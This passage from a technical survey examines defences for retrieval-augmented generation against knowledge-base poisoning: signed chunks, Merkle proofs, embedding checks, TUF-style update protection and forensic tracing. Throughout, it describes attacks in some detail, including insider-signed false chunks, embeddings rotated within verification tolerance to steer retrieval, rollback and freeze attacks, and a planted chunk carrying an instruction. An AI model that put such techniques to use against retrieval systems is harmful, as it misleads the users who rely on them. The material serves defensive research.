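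The tree saves the signer from making a million signatures, but it doesn't save space in each check, because a 640-byte proof is ten times the size of an Ed25519 signature. It is more useful with ML-DSA, whose signatures are almost four times the size of the proof. The tree also fixes the whole set, because adding, removing or reordering a chunk changes the root, although an operator will notice only by rebuilding the tree or checking the number of chunks. Any genuine change also produces a new root, which the publisher has to sign.

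Merkle trees are much older than RAG. *Stampery Blockchain Timestamping Architecture (BTA)* (2017) uses them to tie documents to an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) divides an audio recording into chunks, makes a fingerprint of each, builds a Merkle tree and signs the root. Each chunk's hash also covers the recording's identifier and the chunk's position, so a chunk moved to another recording, or to another place in the same one, fails verification.

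A text version should do the same, and its hash should also cover anything else that goes into the prompt with the chunk. GOV.UK Chat, for example, gives the model the headings above each chunk. If the hash didn't cover those headings, an attacker could leave "£200 a week" unchanged and change the heading above it from last year's date to this year's.

The department's tree is useful only if the charity splits the page exactly as the department did, and operators choose their own ways of splitting text. The department could publish its pages already divided, perhaps by section. Otherwise, the charity can verify the whole page against the department's signature, split it as it likes and sign its own tree. Anyone checking a chunk must then trust the charity that it came from the page. An auditor with the original page and the charity's splitting program could repeat the split and check whether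 the chunks match.

### Checking the evidence for an answer

Once each chunk has a proof, the software can use the proofs to decide what to show the user. Shukla and Joshi presented a protocol that does this, Proof-Carrying Answers, at a security workshop in 2025. It attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every retrieved chunk. The model's answer consists of claims, each linked to the chunks that support it, and the software releases a claim only if all its supporting chunks pass verification.

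Suppose the charity's assistant tells a carer, based on *c*₂ and *c*₃, that they can earn up to £200 a week after deducting certain expenses. If someone has tampered with the chunk on expenses, the software withholds the whole claim, even though the £200 figure is genuine. That may frustrate the carer, but giving them the limit without the right deductions could mislead them.

The protocol relies on a single signer and a fixed snapshot of the document collection. A talk on it, Mindstone's *Proof-Carrying Answers (PCA)*, acknowledges that the protocol catches only tampering after the snapshot and suggests scanning documents before they are added to the collection. A valid proof shows that the cited chunk is intact, but the model may still have misread it. For example, it could cite the genuine page on earnings and give the wrong figure, £2,000.

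For figures, ordinary software can close much of that gap. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the model must link each number in its answer to an entry in a set of authoritative data. A separate program marks the number as verified only if it matches the entry under a stated rule, which might allow rounding. A number with no link, or with a link to an entry that doesn't exist, counts as unverified. The entries can carry their own signatures and Merkle proofs. With the department's rates as the data, the assistant's £2,000 would fail because the signed entry gives £200. The method is less useful for a sentence such as "you can usually still claim if you're studying part-time", which has no single value to compare.

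### Tying embeddings to their text

Retrieval works on embeddings, so an attacker can interfere with it without changing the text of any chunk. Suppose someone with access to the charity's database replaces the embedding of the page on the £200 limit with that of a page about driving licences. The text still passes its check, but carers' questions no longer retrieve it. The attacker could also change the embedding of an old leaflet so that the leaflet comes up first.

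Wanger looked at seven widely used systems for storing embeddings, including Pinecone, Qdrant and Chroma, and found that none had a built-in check for changes to stored embeddings. His remedy, VectorPin, signs a record containing the hash of the text, the hash of the embedding and the name of the model that produced it. The software can then detect whether someone has altered the embedding, swapped the text, substituted a different model or forged the signature. Wanger designed it to stop insiders from smuggling confidential data out of an organisation inside embeddings, but the same check also detects embeddings altered to redirect searches.

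Many databases compress embeddings to save space. An exact hash of the original numbers won't match the compressed version, so the operator has to either keep the originals too or sign the compressed form.

VectorPin detects changes made after signing, but it can't show that an embedding matched its text in the first place. This matters when the embeddings come from someone else. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study small offline devices that receive signed packs of text with ready-made embeddings. Publishers include the embeddings because computing them on such a device is slow. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. The publisher signs both the text and the embeddings, but a dishonest insider could pair harmless text with an embedding chosen to make the system retrieve it for the wrong questions.

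The device can check by computing the embedding again. Unfortunately, two computers rarely get exactly the same numbers, because they round off after each addition and may add in a different order. The obvious solution is to allow some tolerance and accept the supplied embedding *v* for a text *t* if it is close enough to the recomputed one, *f*(*t*):

cos(*v*, *f*(*t*)) ≥ τ

This tolerance lets the attacker turn an embedding through any angle up to arccos τ and still pass the check. Suppose the right chunk's embedding is at 40° to the carer's question and the nearest rival's is at 42°. The attacker needs to turn the rival's embedding by just over 2° to rank it first, and if τ is 0.9986, the check allows about 3°. In general, a question is vulnerable to this attack when the gap between the right chunk and its nearest rival is smaller than the angle the tolerance allows.

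Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured these gaps in five document collections and found that they were often tiny. A tolerance just wide enough for rounding errors exposed up to 5.5% of questions, though many of those involved duplicate documents, where a swap does little harm. A tolerance wide enough to accept embeddings from a compressed version of the model exposed 98% to 100% of questions.

Their solution compares coarse codes instead of exact numbers. The device recomputes the embedding and rounds it to a code, which usually removes small errors, then compares this with the publisher's code. If a value is so close to a boundary that it could round either way, the device accepts either neighbouring code. It then stores its own codes in place of the publisher's, so the publisher has no influence over the final result. In tests on three kinds of computer, every honest embedding passed. While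 the check ran on the Raspberry Pi, the language model on it wrote answers 23% to 31% more slowly.

The charity has an easier option because its assistant runs on a server, which can compute all the embeddings from text the charity has already verified. The charity therefore has no reason to accept anyone else's embeddings.

### Expert committees and proofs of search

Some researchers want to record who issued a document and also whether anyone competent has endorsed its content. In D-RAG, communities of experts vote on each document before it enters a shared knowledge base. The voters do not know who proposed the document or how the others voted. The system then records the document's hash on a blockchain.

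Liu, Che and Li (2026) take this further in a system called TrustRAG, which has no connection with the clustering filter of the same name. Each expert gives a document a hidden score. Cryptography lets a committee of computers add up the scores without revealing any of them, which makes it harder to bribe or threaten an expert. If *n* experts give scores that add up to *S*, and the highest possible score is *S*max, the document's credibility is:

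*w* = *S* / (*n* × *S*max)

If five experts score a page 9, 8, 10, 7 and 9 out of 10, its credibility is 43/50, or 0.86. The search then ranks documents by a weighted sum of credibility and similarity to the question. A page with poor credibility can therefore still reach the prompt if it matches the question closely enough and the operator gives similarity most of the weight.

The scheme needs little computing time, all of it before anyone asks a question. Each expert's computer took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds to prove that a vote was valid, using the faster of two methods, and combining 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. The experts' time is surely the larger expense, but the tests didn't measure it. Paying several benefits specialists to read each page might make sense for a national guide, but not for a support ticket. Liu, Che and Li also say that a high score means the experts approved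 the content, not that it is true or safe, and they leave prompt injection out of scope.

Valid signatures don't show that the search returned the right chunks. If the charity pays another company to store and search its documents, that company could leave out the current page and return an older one that is also properly signed. A zero-knowledge proof can address this by letting the company prove that it carried out an agreed calculation correctly, without revealing the data it used.

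VeriRAG produces such proofs for approximate search, which finds close matches without comparing the question with every chunk. Liu, Che and Li report that, for a 37-gigabyte dataset, a proof took 96 seconds to make and 3 seconds to check. That is too long for a carer to wait for an answer, but the charity could ask for proofs of a random sample of past searches. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a common type of index that sorts embeddings into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. Its proof covers the choice of clusters, the score of every chunk in them and the final selection. Neither system helps if a false page was already in the collection, because a correctly run search can still return it.

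### Publishers that already sign

A few publishers already sign their documents, mostly in law and computer security. The US Government Publishing Office digitally signs the PDF edition of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and official notices. Readers can use ordinary PDF software to check whether anyone has changed a notice since the office signed it.

This is less useful to a RAG system. The signature covers the whole PDF, so it can't be used to check the text once a loader has extracted it and split it into chunks. The web version is easier for a loader to read, but it isn't the official edition and doesn't carry the PDF's signature. An operator who wants signed chunks would have to verify the PDF, extract the text from it, and sign the chunks itself.

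Security advisories, the notices software companies issue about flaws in their products, are a better fit. Many companies now publish them in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format designed for software to read. A company that wants the standard's "trusted provider" status must publish a hash and a signature file with every advisory, as Red Hat does. The signed file includes a version number and dates. Because it is structured text, it has no page layout in which to hide anything, and a loader can check the signature before splitting the text. An assistant that tells engineers which updates to install could require signatures from its main suppliers now, whereas the advice charity would first have to persuade the department to start signing.

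## How are updates, withdrawals and compromised sources handled?

A signature stays valid after the document it covers goes out of date. Suppose that last year the department signed a page giving the carers' earnings limit as £180 (another invented figure). The limit is now £200, but anyone who kept last year's page can serve it to the charity's loader, and it will pass the signature check and the hash comparison. The attacker doesn't need a private key, because the department did sign the page.

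The signed record includes a version and a time, so the loader can detect that the page is a year old. But some guidance goes unchanged for years, so age alone is a poor reason to reject a page. The loader has to check whether a newer page exists, and it can't do that from the old page alone.

### Attacks that need no forgery

Software developers ran into this problem long before RAG. Linux users install programs with a package manager, which often downloads them from a mirror, an outside organisation's copy of the main server. In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined ten package managers and found that someone controlling a mirror could attack the users of all ten, including the seven that checked signatures. The researchers also used false credentials to get an official mirror on all five Linux distributions they tried.

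One method is a rollback attack, in which the attacker serves an older version than the client has already seen. For example, the charity loads the £200 page in April, and in June someone who has broken into the department's web server puts the £180 page back. Most package managers in the 2008 study refused to replace an installed program with an older version. A simple RAG loader may lack that protection and overwrite the stored page with whatever it finds at the address. If it restored the £180 page, carers would turn down hours they could have worked.

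In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps serving what the client already has, so the client never learns of anything newer. All ten package managers were vulnerable. *Attacks on Package Managers*, a web page by the same researchers, describes a mirror that keeps sending an old, correctly signed list of files, leaving the user with an insecure version of the encryption software OpenSSL. The charity's loader could similarly keep receiving the £180 page long after the department published the new one.

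An attacker can also combine genuine files from different versions, which The Update Framework's *Security* page calls a mix-and-match attack. Suppose that when the department raised the limit to £200, it also stopped letting carers deduct pension contributions. An attacker who serves this year's page on the limit with last year's page on deductions can get the assistant to describe a combination of rules that was never in force. A Merkle tree prevents this within a page, but not between two pages that the department signed separately.

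An insider at the charity could do any of this without touching the department's website, by restoring old chunks from a backup together with their valid provenance records.

### Version numbers, expiry dates and lists

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on these findings. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) describe the design in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*. They argue that an updater has to check the content of each file, whether news of updates is arriving in time, and whether the files belong together. A signature on each file covers only its content.

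TUF gives four roles their own keys. The right-hand column shows how a government department might use them for guidance:

| Role | What it signs | In the department |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Senior staff keep these keys offline and seldom use them |
| Targets | A list of current files, with a hash for each | The benefits team lists its current pages |
| Snapshot | The version number of every such list | One statement covers all the teams' lists |
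| Timestamp | A short-lived statement identifying the latest snapshot | A server signs a new one every day |

Suppose the charity's loader last accepted timestamp statement number 400. At the next check, the loader downloads the current statement and confirms that the signature is valid, the number is no lower than 400 and the expiry time hasn't passed. The statement gives the hash of the latest snapshot, the snapshot gives the version of each team's list, and the benefits team's list gives the hash of each current page. The loader accepts a page only if its hash is on that list.

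Last year's page now fails because its hash isn't on the current list. To get the loader to accept it, an attacker must also serve last year's list, with its snapshot and timestamp statement. The loader rejects that timestamp statement because its number is below 400 and it expired long ago. The snapshot also stops the attacker from combining this year's list from one team with last year's from another.

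Version numbers don't prevent a freeze, because the attacker can replay the latest statement that the loader has already accepted. They also don't help a newly installed assistant, which has no earlier number to compare. Both cases depend on the expiry time. If each statement is valid for a period *L* and the loader checks at intervals of *P*, an attacker can keep an outdated page in use without any check failing for at most:

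*L* + *P*

With daily statements and weekly checks, an attacker could keep the page out of date for up to eight days. Weekly checks could leave it out of date for seven days even without an attack, so the attacker gains only one. If the department signed new statements once a year, the attacker could gain a year.

An expired statement shows that something is wrong but doesn't deliver the new page. TUF leaves the response to the software that uses it. The charity's assistant could stop answering questions about rates or give the last confirmed figure with its date. The department must also keep its signing server running, because every operator's check will fail if the server breaks down over a long weekend.

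The lists are small. When Samuel and colleagues tried the design on Python's public collection of more than 8,000 code libraries, each with its own list of files, the snapshot took about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed.

### Withdrawing trust from a key

TUF can also require several signatures for a role, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge that role's files. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay on a server that signs automatically. A thief with only that key can prolong a freeze, but only until one of the other signed files expires.

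When a publisher learns that someone has misused its signing key, it has to get everyone to stop trusting that key. In 2008, an attacker got malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, signed with Red Hat's key. Samuel and colleagues note that Red Hat had no secure way to withdraw its users' trust in the key or the signed programs. Under TUF, the root role signs a new list of keys that leaves out the misused one. An attacker could also try to keep users on the old list, which is one reason to give the list an expiry date.

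An attacker who briefly controls the signing server can publish a statement with a very high version number, such as 1,000,000,000. Clients then treat every genuine statement as a rollback. TUF's term for this is a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, and clients then discard the version numbers they had stored.

A publisher, or someone holding its keys, could also give different operators different lists with the same version number. A public, add-only log of signed files makes this easier to discover if clients refuse anything that isn't in it. If the department checks the log, it can also spot entries that its staff never made, but some operators may already have loaded the false page by then.

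This is a lot to implement for a department that only wants to protect its benefit rates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* divides the framework into key protection, delegation and freeze prevention, and points out that developers can use one part without the others. The department could start small by adding an expiry date to each signed page.

### What RAG designs have borrowed

The closest counterpart in RAG is the "knowledge pack", a signed bundle of passages and their index for devices that work offline. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) gave each pack a signed list of file hashes, a sequence number, an expiry time, the name of the embedding model and the identity of the signing key. The device installs a pack only if its signing key is on the device's trusted list and not revoked, its sequence number is higher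 than the installed pack's, it hasn't expired and its embedding model matches the device's.

In tests of nine kinds of malicious update, a checker that verified only signatures and hashes accepted six, while the full checker rejected all nine. Verifying a pack of 950 passages took 4.4 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi.

The first version of the researchers' full checker accepted a signature from any key the device had ever trusted, but checked for revocation only against the key named in the pack. An attacker with a revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in it and get it installed. The researchers caught this mistake in review and repeated the tests. The mistake is a good reason to use an established library where one exists.

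Feretzakis and Papaspyridis extended the design in *Signed but Steerable*, their later paper on embeddings. A single key can add chunks, but replacing or deleting a chunk requires signatures from several editors, and a log records the pack's history. This version rejected all 12 attacks on the update process.

Someone with the key for additions can still forge an update by adding a chunk that says the limit has risen to £900, without touching the page that gives £200. To catch such additions, the device used a small language model to judge whether a new chunk contradicts existing sentences. The check held back a harmless addition and mishandled a poisoned one that didn't overlap with the existing text. In a separate test on near-copies of a passage with one fact changed, this kind of model did worse than guessing because it treated shared wording as agreement.

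A department may publish April's benefit rates in February, so the document with the latest version number isn't always the one in force. *MedBeads* (2026), a design for medical records, addresses this with signed releases of medical rules that state when they were published and the period they apply to. When the system starts, it refuses any release that has expired, been revoked or been altered.

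| Remedy | What it limits | RAG designs that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers that can only rise | Rollback | Knowledge packs |
| Expiry dates | Freeze | Knowledge packs, MedBeads |
| Signed list of current files | Mixed versions | Knowledge packs, within each pack |
| Several signers | Misuse of one key | Knowledge packs, for changes and deletions |
| Separate keys for separate jobs | Misuse of one key | Knowledge packs |
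| Transparency log | Conflicting histories | Knowledge packs |

Most of the entries belong to one small team's prototype. An operator that loads pages from many publishers would have a harder job. A pack has one publisher and arrives whole, so its signed list covers everything in it, but the charity would need a current list from every department.

### Old versions that nobody removed

Even without an attacker, a RAG system may use outdated text because the old version is still in the knowledge base. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example from the documentation of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. A user asks how stable a particular function is in version 15.14.0. An ordinary RAG system retrieves similar but conflicting passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2, and the model gets the answer wrong even though the right passage is among them.

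*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer that decides which documents a search may use. A reviewer approves each version, and the search covers only approved, current ones. Each version's hash covers its text, author, time and version number. The hashes form a chain, so changing an old version breaks the links after it. Periodic checkpoints record the state of the whole collection. If a carer complained in September about an answer from May, the charity could work out which version of the page the assistant had used.

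Anyone can compute a hash, so the charity would also have to sign a recent one or store it where nobody able to rewrite the history could change it.

Sulpovar and colleagues tested their system on 30 questions for which the collection also contained outdated versions. It passed 97% of the time, compared with 90% to 93% for an ordinary keyword search, a difference of only one or two answers. It also used about a third as much input text. The reduction in input text is better evidence that the method is useful, and the case for removing old versions hardly depends on this experiment.

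They also repeated the same searches on a collection of 1,060 documents. A common type of embedding search, which trades some accuracy for speed, returned different sets of documents on different runs for 80% of the questions. An operator investigating a bad answer therefore can't count on finding the responsible chunk by asking the question again.

### Withdrawn documents

A signature remains valid after the publisher withdraws the document, as when a journal retracts a paper or a government repeals a rule. A publisher that keeps a signed list of current documents can withdraw one by leaving it off the next list. Otherwise, the operator has to find out about the withdrawal some other way.

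A language model is unlikely to identify a retracted article as retracted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88%. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, the reasons it gave were often wrong.

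The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they made 28 false claims of retraction from titles and abstracts, and 55 from the full text. This low error rate doesn't by itself show that the models can identify retractions, because a model that always answered "not retracted" would make no such mistakes. Thelwall tested the models' own knowledge of retractions, not how a RAG system handles a retracted paper that it retrieves. But if the paper is in the knowledge base without a retraction notice, the model has little else to rely on. An operator can fix this by looking up each paper's status in a current database and storing the result with the paper's chunks.

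A system can mark a record as invalid and still return it to an agent that acts on it, unless something checks during retrieval that the record is current. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines this risk in five memory systems for AI agents. The charity's search should therefore exclude repealed rules before ranking the results, because labelling a rule "repealed" in the prompt would leave the model to decide whether to use it.

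The same paper describes two systems that handle out-of-date facts automatically, but both look risky if an attacker can write to the collection. MemStrata marks an old value as invalid when a newer statement replaces it. Unless it also checks who made the newer statement, a forged notice of a £900 limit could invalidate the true figure. ConflictRAG ranks conflicting sources partly by signs of authority and recency in their text, the same signs that AuthChain and CorruptRAG fake.

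Deleting a document may leave behind things the system has made from it, such as summaries, saved notes or a network of facts. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studied how to remove the influence of 61 retracted documents from a graph of facts and summaries that a language model had built from a document collection. One way to check such a removal is to rebuild the graph without those documents and compare it with the original.

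This failed because the model made different choices each time. Rebuilding the graph from the same documents changed 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted documents changed only 6,248. The two graphs built from the same documents had no summaries in common. The comparison would work if the program always produced the same output from the same input. Otherwise, the researchers conclude, the system must record what each item is based on when it creates the item, because nobody can reliably work this out afterwards. The charity's assistant would need to record the sources of its saved notes in the same way, so that deleting a page could also delete the notes drawn from it.

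### RAGtrap

RAGtrap, the software by Kapelinski and Kreutz, signs a provenance record for each chunk, mainly to help with cleaning up after an attack. Suppose the charity discovers that a small advice website it loads has been publishing false benefit rates. The staff need to find and delete everything that came from that site without losing anything else.

RAGtrap keeps two indices. The first lists chunks by hash. To trace a suspicious passage, the software computes its hash, looks up the matching records, checks a signature and returns the name of the source. If no record matches, or if different sources supplied the same text, it returns no name. The second index lists chunks by source. When the operator revokes a source, RAGtrap deletes every chunk listed under it and blocks anything more from it. A source is a party, such as the owner of a website, so two pages on the same site count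 as one source.

In the first experiment, Kapelinski and Kreutz used the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions. They took the top ten passages for each question, which gave 1,000 suspects, half of them poisoned. Each RAGtrap lookup took 78.7 microseconds and needed no language model. When the text was exactly as stored, RAGtrap traced 99% of the poisoned passages to their source. It missed five of the 500 because the same text was also on record under a harmless source. An attacker might exploit this by posting the same passage on two websites, although staff could inspect both records by hand.

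The researchers then rewrote some of the suspect passages before looking them up, to imitate an investigator working from a slightly altered copy:

| Chance that each passage was rewritten | Share traced to its source |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

These results are close to what one would expect, because an exact hash never matches altered text. If 30% of the passages change, the share traced should be about 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.69. In practice, the result depends on where the investigator gets the text. A passage read straight from the knowledge base will match, but one copied from a chat log or downloaded again from the website may differ by a character and fail. Kapelinski and Kreutz therefore advise operators to log the identifiers of the chunks behind each answer. That log needs protection too, because administrators can usually alter ordinary database logs, as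 *TrustChain-RAG* (2026) points out.

The second experiment compared ways of removing poisoned chunks. The researchers made 206 documents containing 672 harmless chunks and added three poisoned chunks to each, 618 in all. Deleting every affected document removed all 1,290 chunks, 52% of which were harmless. Revoking the attacker's source removed only the 618 poisoned chunks.

The perfect result depends on how the test assigned sources. The original data didn't record who supplied each passage, so the researchers used the poison labels to give the planted passages one source and the harmless passages others, even within the same document. A real loader may not be able to separate them. If a stranger posts a false benefit rate in the comments under a charity's article, the loader will probably record the website as the source of both. Revoking the site would then delete both the comment and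 the article.

The same applies if an attacker breaks into the department's website and alters one page. Revoking the department would remove all its guidance, including hundreds of correct pages. The records include the time of admission, so an operator could instead delete only what arrived after the break-in, but RAGtrap can revoke only by source.

### Tracing poison from the text alone

An operator that kept no records can still try to work out which passages caused a bad answer. RAGForensics, introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), retrieves the answer's source passages again and asks a language model whether each one is poisoned. RAGOrigin, introduced in *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each passage on how highly it ranked in the search, how closely its meaning matches and how strongly it influenced the answer, then divides the passages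 into two groups by their scores.

Kapelinski and Kreutz ran both on the same 1,000 suspects, using a small language model on their own computer:

| | RAGtrap | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it works out | Who supplied the passage | Whether the passage is poisoned | Whether the passage is poisoned |
| Needs records from ingestion | Yes | No | No |
| Time per passage | 78.7 microseconds | 1.7 seconds | 64.5 milliseconds |
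| Requests to a language model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Poisoned passages found | Not applicable | 96% | 100% |
| Harmless passages wrongly flagged | Not applicable | 13% | 1% |

RAGtrap's main advantage is that once it has the name of the source behind a bad answer, it can find everything else from that source, including false pages that nobody has asked about yet. Its speed matters less, because investigators can usually wait the 17 seconds RAGForensics would take to check the ten passages behind one bad answer. RAGtrap's lookup was about 21,000 times as fast as RAGForensics and 800 times as fast as RAGOrigin.

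The methods work better together. RAGOrigin could identify the poisoned passage, RAGtrap could identify its source, and a member of staff could decide whether to revoke that source. The human check is important because, with one poisoned passage among ten, RAGForensics would wrongly flag about one of the other nine on average, and automatic revocation could remove an honest publisher. These figures also come from PoisonedRAG, whose passages start with a copy of the question. A forged update written like a real notice might be harder to detect, though the investigator would at least know that the answer was wrong.

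### What it costs to keep the records

Signing takes little compute. On one thread of an ordinary desktop processor, signing a chunk took 55.7 microseconds, compared with 29.0 microseconds for HMAC. Signing the largest collection in the experiments, 4.4 million chunks, would therefore take about four minutes. Each chunk's record takes up 575 bytes, so the largest collection needs about 2.5 GB.

Deleting 100 chunks from that collection took 42.8 microseconds with the source index and 208 milliseconds without it. Either would be fast enough for the charity. Both times are for a prototype that holds everything in memory. A real clean-up would also have to update the database on disk, remove the embeddings and clear any stored answers based on the deleted chunks.

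The larger burden is probably staff time, because RAGtrap does nothing until someone notices the attack. The prototype admits every chunk, even those its automatic detectors flag. If no carer complains about the £900 figure and no detector flags it, the false page stays in the knowledge base.

RAGtrap also assumes that the operator is honest and keeps the signing key safe. An insider with the key could sign a false record that attributes a planted page to the department, and staff following that record would revoke the wrong source. Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest dividing control of the key among several people, but they haven't built this yet.

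## How much poisoning does signing stop?

In principle, a signature check stops all attackers except those who can produce a valid signature. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested this on a design for US government agencies. The results here come from the paper's first version, dated 1 April 2026 (a second version changed the method).

RAGShield has five layers. The first admits a document only if it has a valid signature from a trusted source. The second favours trusted sources in the search. The third compares each new document's embedding with those already stored and flags, for example, a document that covers the same subject as an official page but doesn't closely match it. The last two add source details to prompts and citations, and keep an audit trail.

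Patil loaded 500 Wikipedia passages and asked 200 questions from Natural Questions. The 63 attack documents fell into five groups, according to what the attacker could do:

| Attacker | Attack documents | No defence | Signing layer alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger with an invalid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a validly signed file | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
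| Insider with a valid key | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who also knows how RAGShield works | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signing removed every attack by outsiders and forgers. It made no difference to insiders, whose signatures were valid.

The files with hidden text also had valid signatures, so the signature check can't explain the zero in that row. The first layer caught them because it strips out invisible text before computing the hash, and blocks any document that loses more than 20% of its length. A long page with one hidden sentence would stay under that limit, though the stripping might still remove the sentence.

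The third layer alone also scored 0% against all five attackers, so the experiment doesn't show that signing adds anything to it. The full system stayed at 0% when Patil varied the thresholds over a wide range. Patil takes this as a sign of robustness, but it may mean the attack documents were easy to tell apart from the rest.

One attack, in which an insider changed a single number in each of 20 stored passages (for example, 1788 to 1789), succeeded against the full system 17.5% of the time. The third layer examines only new documents, and the edits barely changed the embeddings (the average similarity to the originals was 0.9964). RAGShield also checked documents only at ingestion, and Patil recommends checking their hashes again later. The attack therefore succeeded more because of this missing hash check than because of a limit of signatures.

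RAGShield also does worse if the knowledge base already contains poison, because the third layer treats the stored documents as its reference. Attacks still failed when 2% of the existing documents were false, but 5.7% succeeded when 5% were false, and 12.9% succeeded when 10% to 20% were false. This test appears to have been smaller, with roughly 225 documents and 70 questions, judging by the document counts and error ranges.

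### How much the test shows

The zeros for outsiders and forgers are believable, but mostly because any sound signature scheme would have rejected the same documents. Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC and left out the difficult practical parts, such as persuading publishers to sign, distributing their keys and agreeing on the exact text.

The success rates without a defence, 8% to 13%, are far below the about 90% that PoisonedRAG achieved, partly because ten documents can't target 200 questions. An 8% success rate means the attack worked on 16 questions, which is weak evidence of an insider's chances on one chosen question. The implementation lists no language model, so the main experiment also seems to have measured what the search returned. Patil assessed the effect on a model's answers separately, in ten invented scenarios.

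The comparison with other defences is weaker still, because Patil wrote simplified versions of them and the originals may perform differently. Attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time against the simplified RobustRAG and 7.5% to 12.5% of the time against the simplified RAGDefender, a filter that looks for outliers. The test also used only 500 passages, so it can't show how the third layer would perform on the millions of documents that a government system might hold.

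### Other tests of signing

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested signing against attacks that nearly always worked without it. The target was an AI assistant whose memory held ten genuine policies from an invented company. In each of 15 scenarios, an attacker added one to three false policies, such as a higher spending limit. The defence attached an HMAC code to each entry when the assistant saved it and, during retrieval, ignored entries without a valid code.

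Attackers who wrote directly to the database succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios without the defence and in none with it. The assistant answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly with or without the defence. Each attack success rate comes from only 15 trials, but a fall from at least 14 successes to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

Attackers who were legitimate users of the assistant still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. They didn't have to steal a key, because the assistant's software signs whatever it saves from a conversation.

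Sharma's second defence narrows this gap by having the assistant answer five times, each time from a random sample of the retrieved entries, and return the majority verdict. With 20 genuine entries in the memory, one false entry succeeded 8.0% of the time. With 10 genuine entries and three false ones, the attack still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used real Ed25519 signatures on their knowledge packs. Their device refused both a pack with an altered passage and a pack signed with an unknown key. They then took 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each and signed a new pack containing them with the publisher's key. The device accepted the pack, and the model got none of the 30 right. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

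In a later test of signed packs, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added one chunk that contained an instruction and had an embedding that didn't match its text. When the device didn't check embeddings, the chunk reached the top three for all 100 questions.

These tests agree on the main result, but all of them are small. None used a large knowledge base that mixed unsigned material with documents signed by several real publishers, as most operators would have to.

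### Does a small unsigned share mean a small risk?

Patil offers a formula for a knowledge base in which some documents are still unsigned. If *p* is the signed share and the attacker can't forge signatures:

success rate with signing ≤ (1 − *p*) × success rate without signing

If an attack normally works 97% of the time, signing 99% of the documents should reduce its success rate to 0.97% or less. Patil reasons that the attacker can add text only to the unsigned part.

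That is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the system searches signed and unsigned documents together, because the search picks the closest matches whether or not they are signed.

Suppose the charity has 10,000 chunks and 9,900 of them are signed. The 100 unsigned chunks include five that an attacker planted about the carers' earnings limit. The planted chunks have similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.95 for the question, and the best signed chunk scores 0.88, so the planted chunks fill all five places in the prompt, as they would if nothing were signed. The attack still works 97% of the time, a hundred times the supposed maximum.

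Experiments without signatures show that the unsigned share of a collection matters little. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents per question in two collections of scientific and medical texts. The planted documents made up 0.10% of one collection and 0.14% of the other. With a modern embedding model, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 98.8% of questions in one collection and for all questions in the other. If every genuine document had been signed, the formula would have predicted no more than about 0.1%.

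The attacker didn't need to know the whole question, either. On long questions, planted documents containing four of the question's words, chosen at random, reached the top ten results 89.5% of the time in a search that matched both keywords and meaning. Sung and colleagues measured only retrieval, not the answers.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did measure answers, repeating the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. With no defence, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. If all the genuine passages had been signed, the formula's limit would have been well below 0.1%.

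The formula does hold in one case, when the system refuses everything unsigned. An outsider's planted text then never enters the search, so the system retrieves the same chunks as it would without an attack, and the success rate is zero. Patil states this as the case where *p* is 1, but it requires only that the search exclude unsigned documents. If the department signs 60% of its guidance and the charity ignores the rest, the assistant can't use the other 40%, but it is as safe from this attacker as it would be if the department signed everything.

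The zero also depends on the collection having no earlier poison and on the attacker being unable to use or add a trusted key.

### Ranking by trust

An operator that can't afford to ignore unsigned text could rank it lower. RAGShield sorts sources into five tiers and gives each a trust value, τ:

| Tier | US examples | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Federal Register, federal statutes | 1.0 |
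| Official | Agencies' own publications | 0.8 |
| Institutional | Reports from the government's auditors | 0.6 |
| Public | Comments from members of the public | 0.3 |
| Unknown | Unsigned or older material | 0.1 |

The search then multiplies each chunk's similarity by its trust value:

score = cos(*q*, *c*) × τ^α

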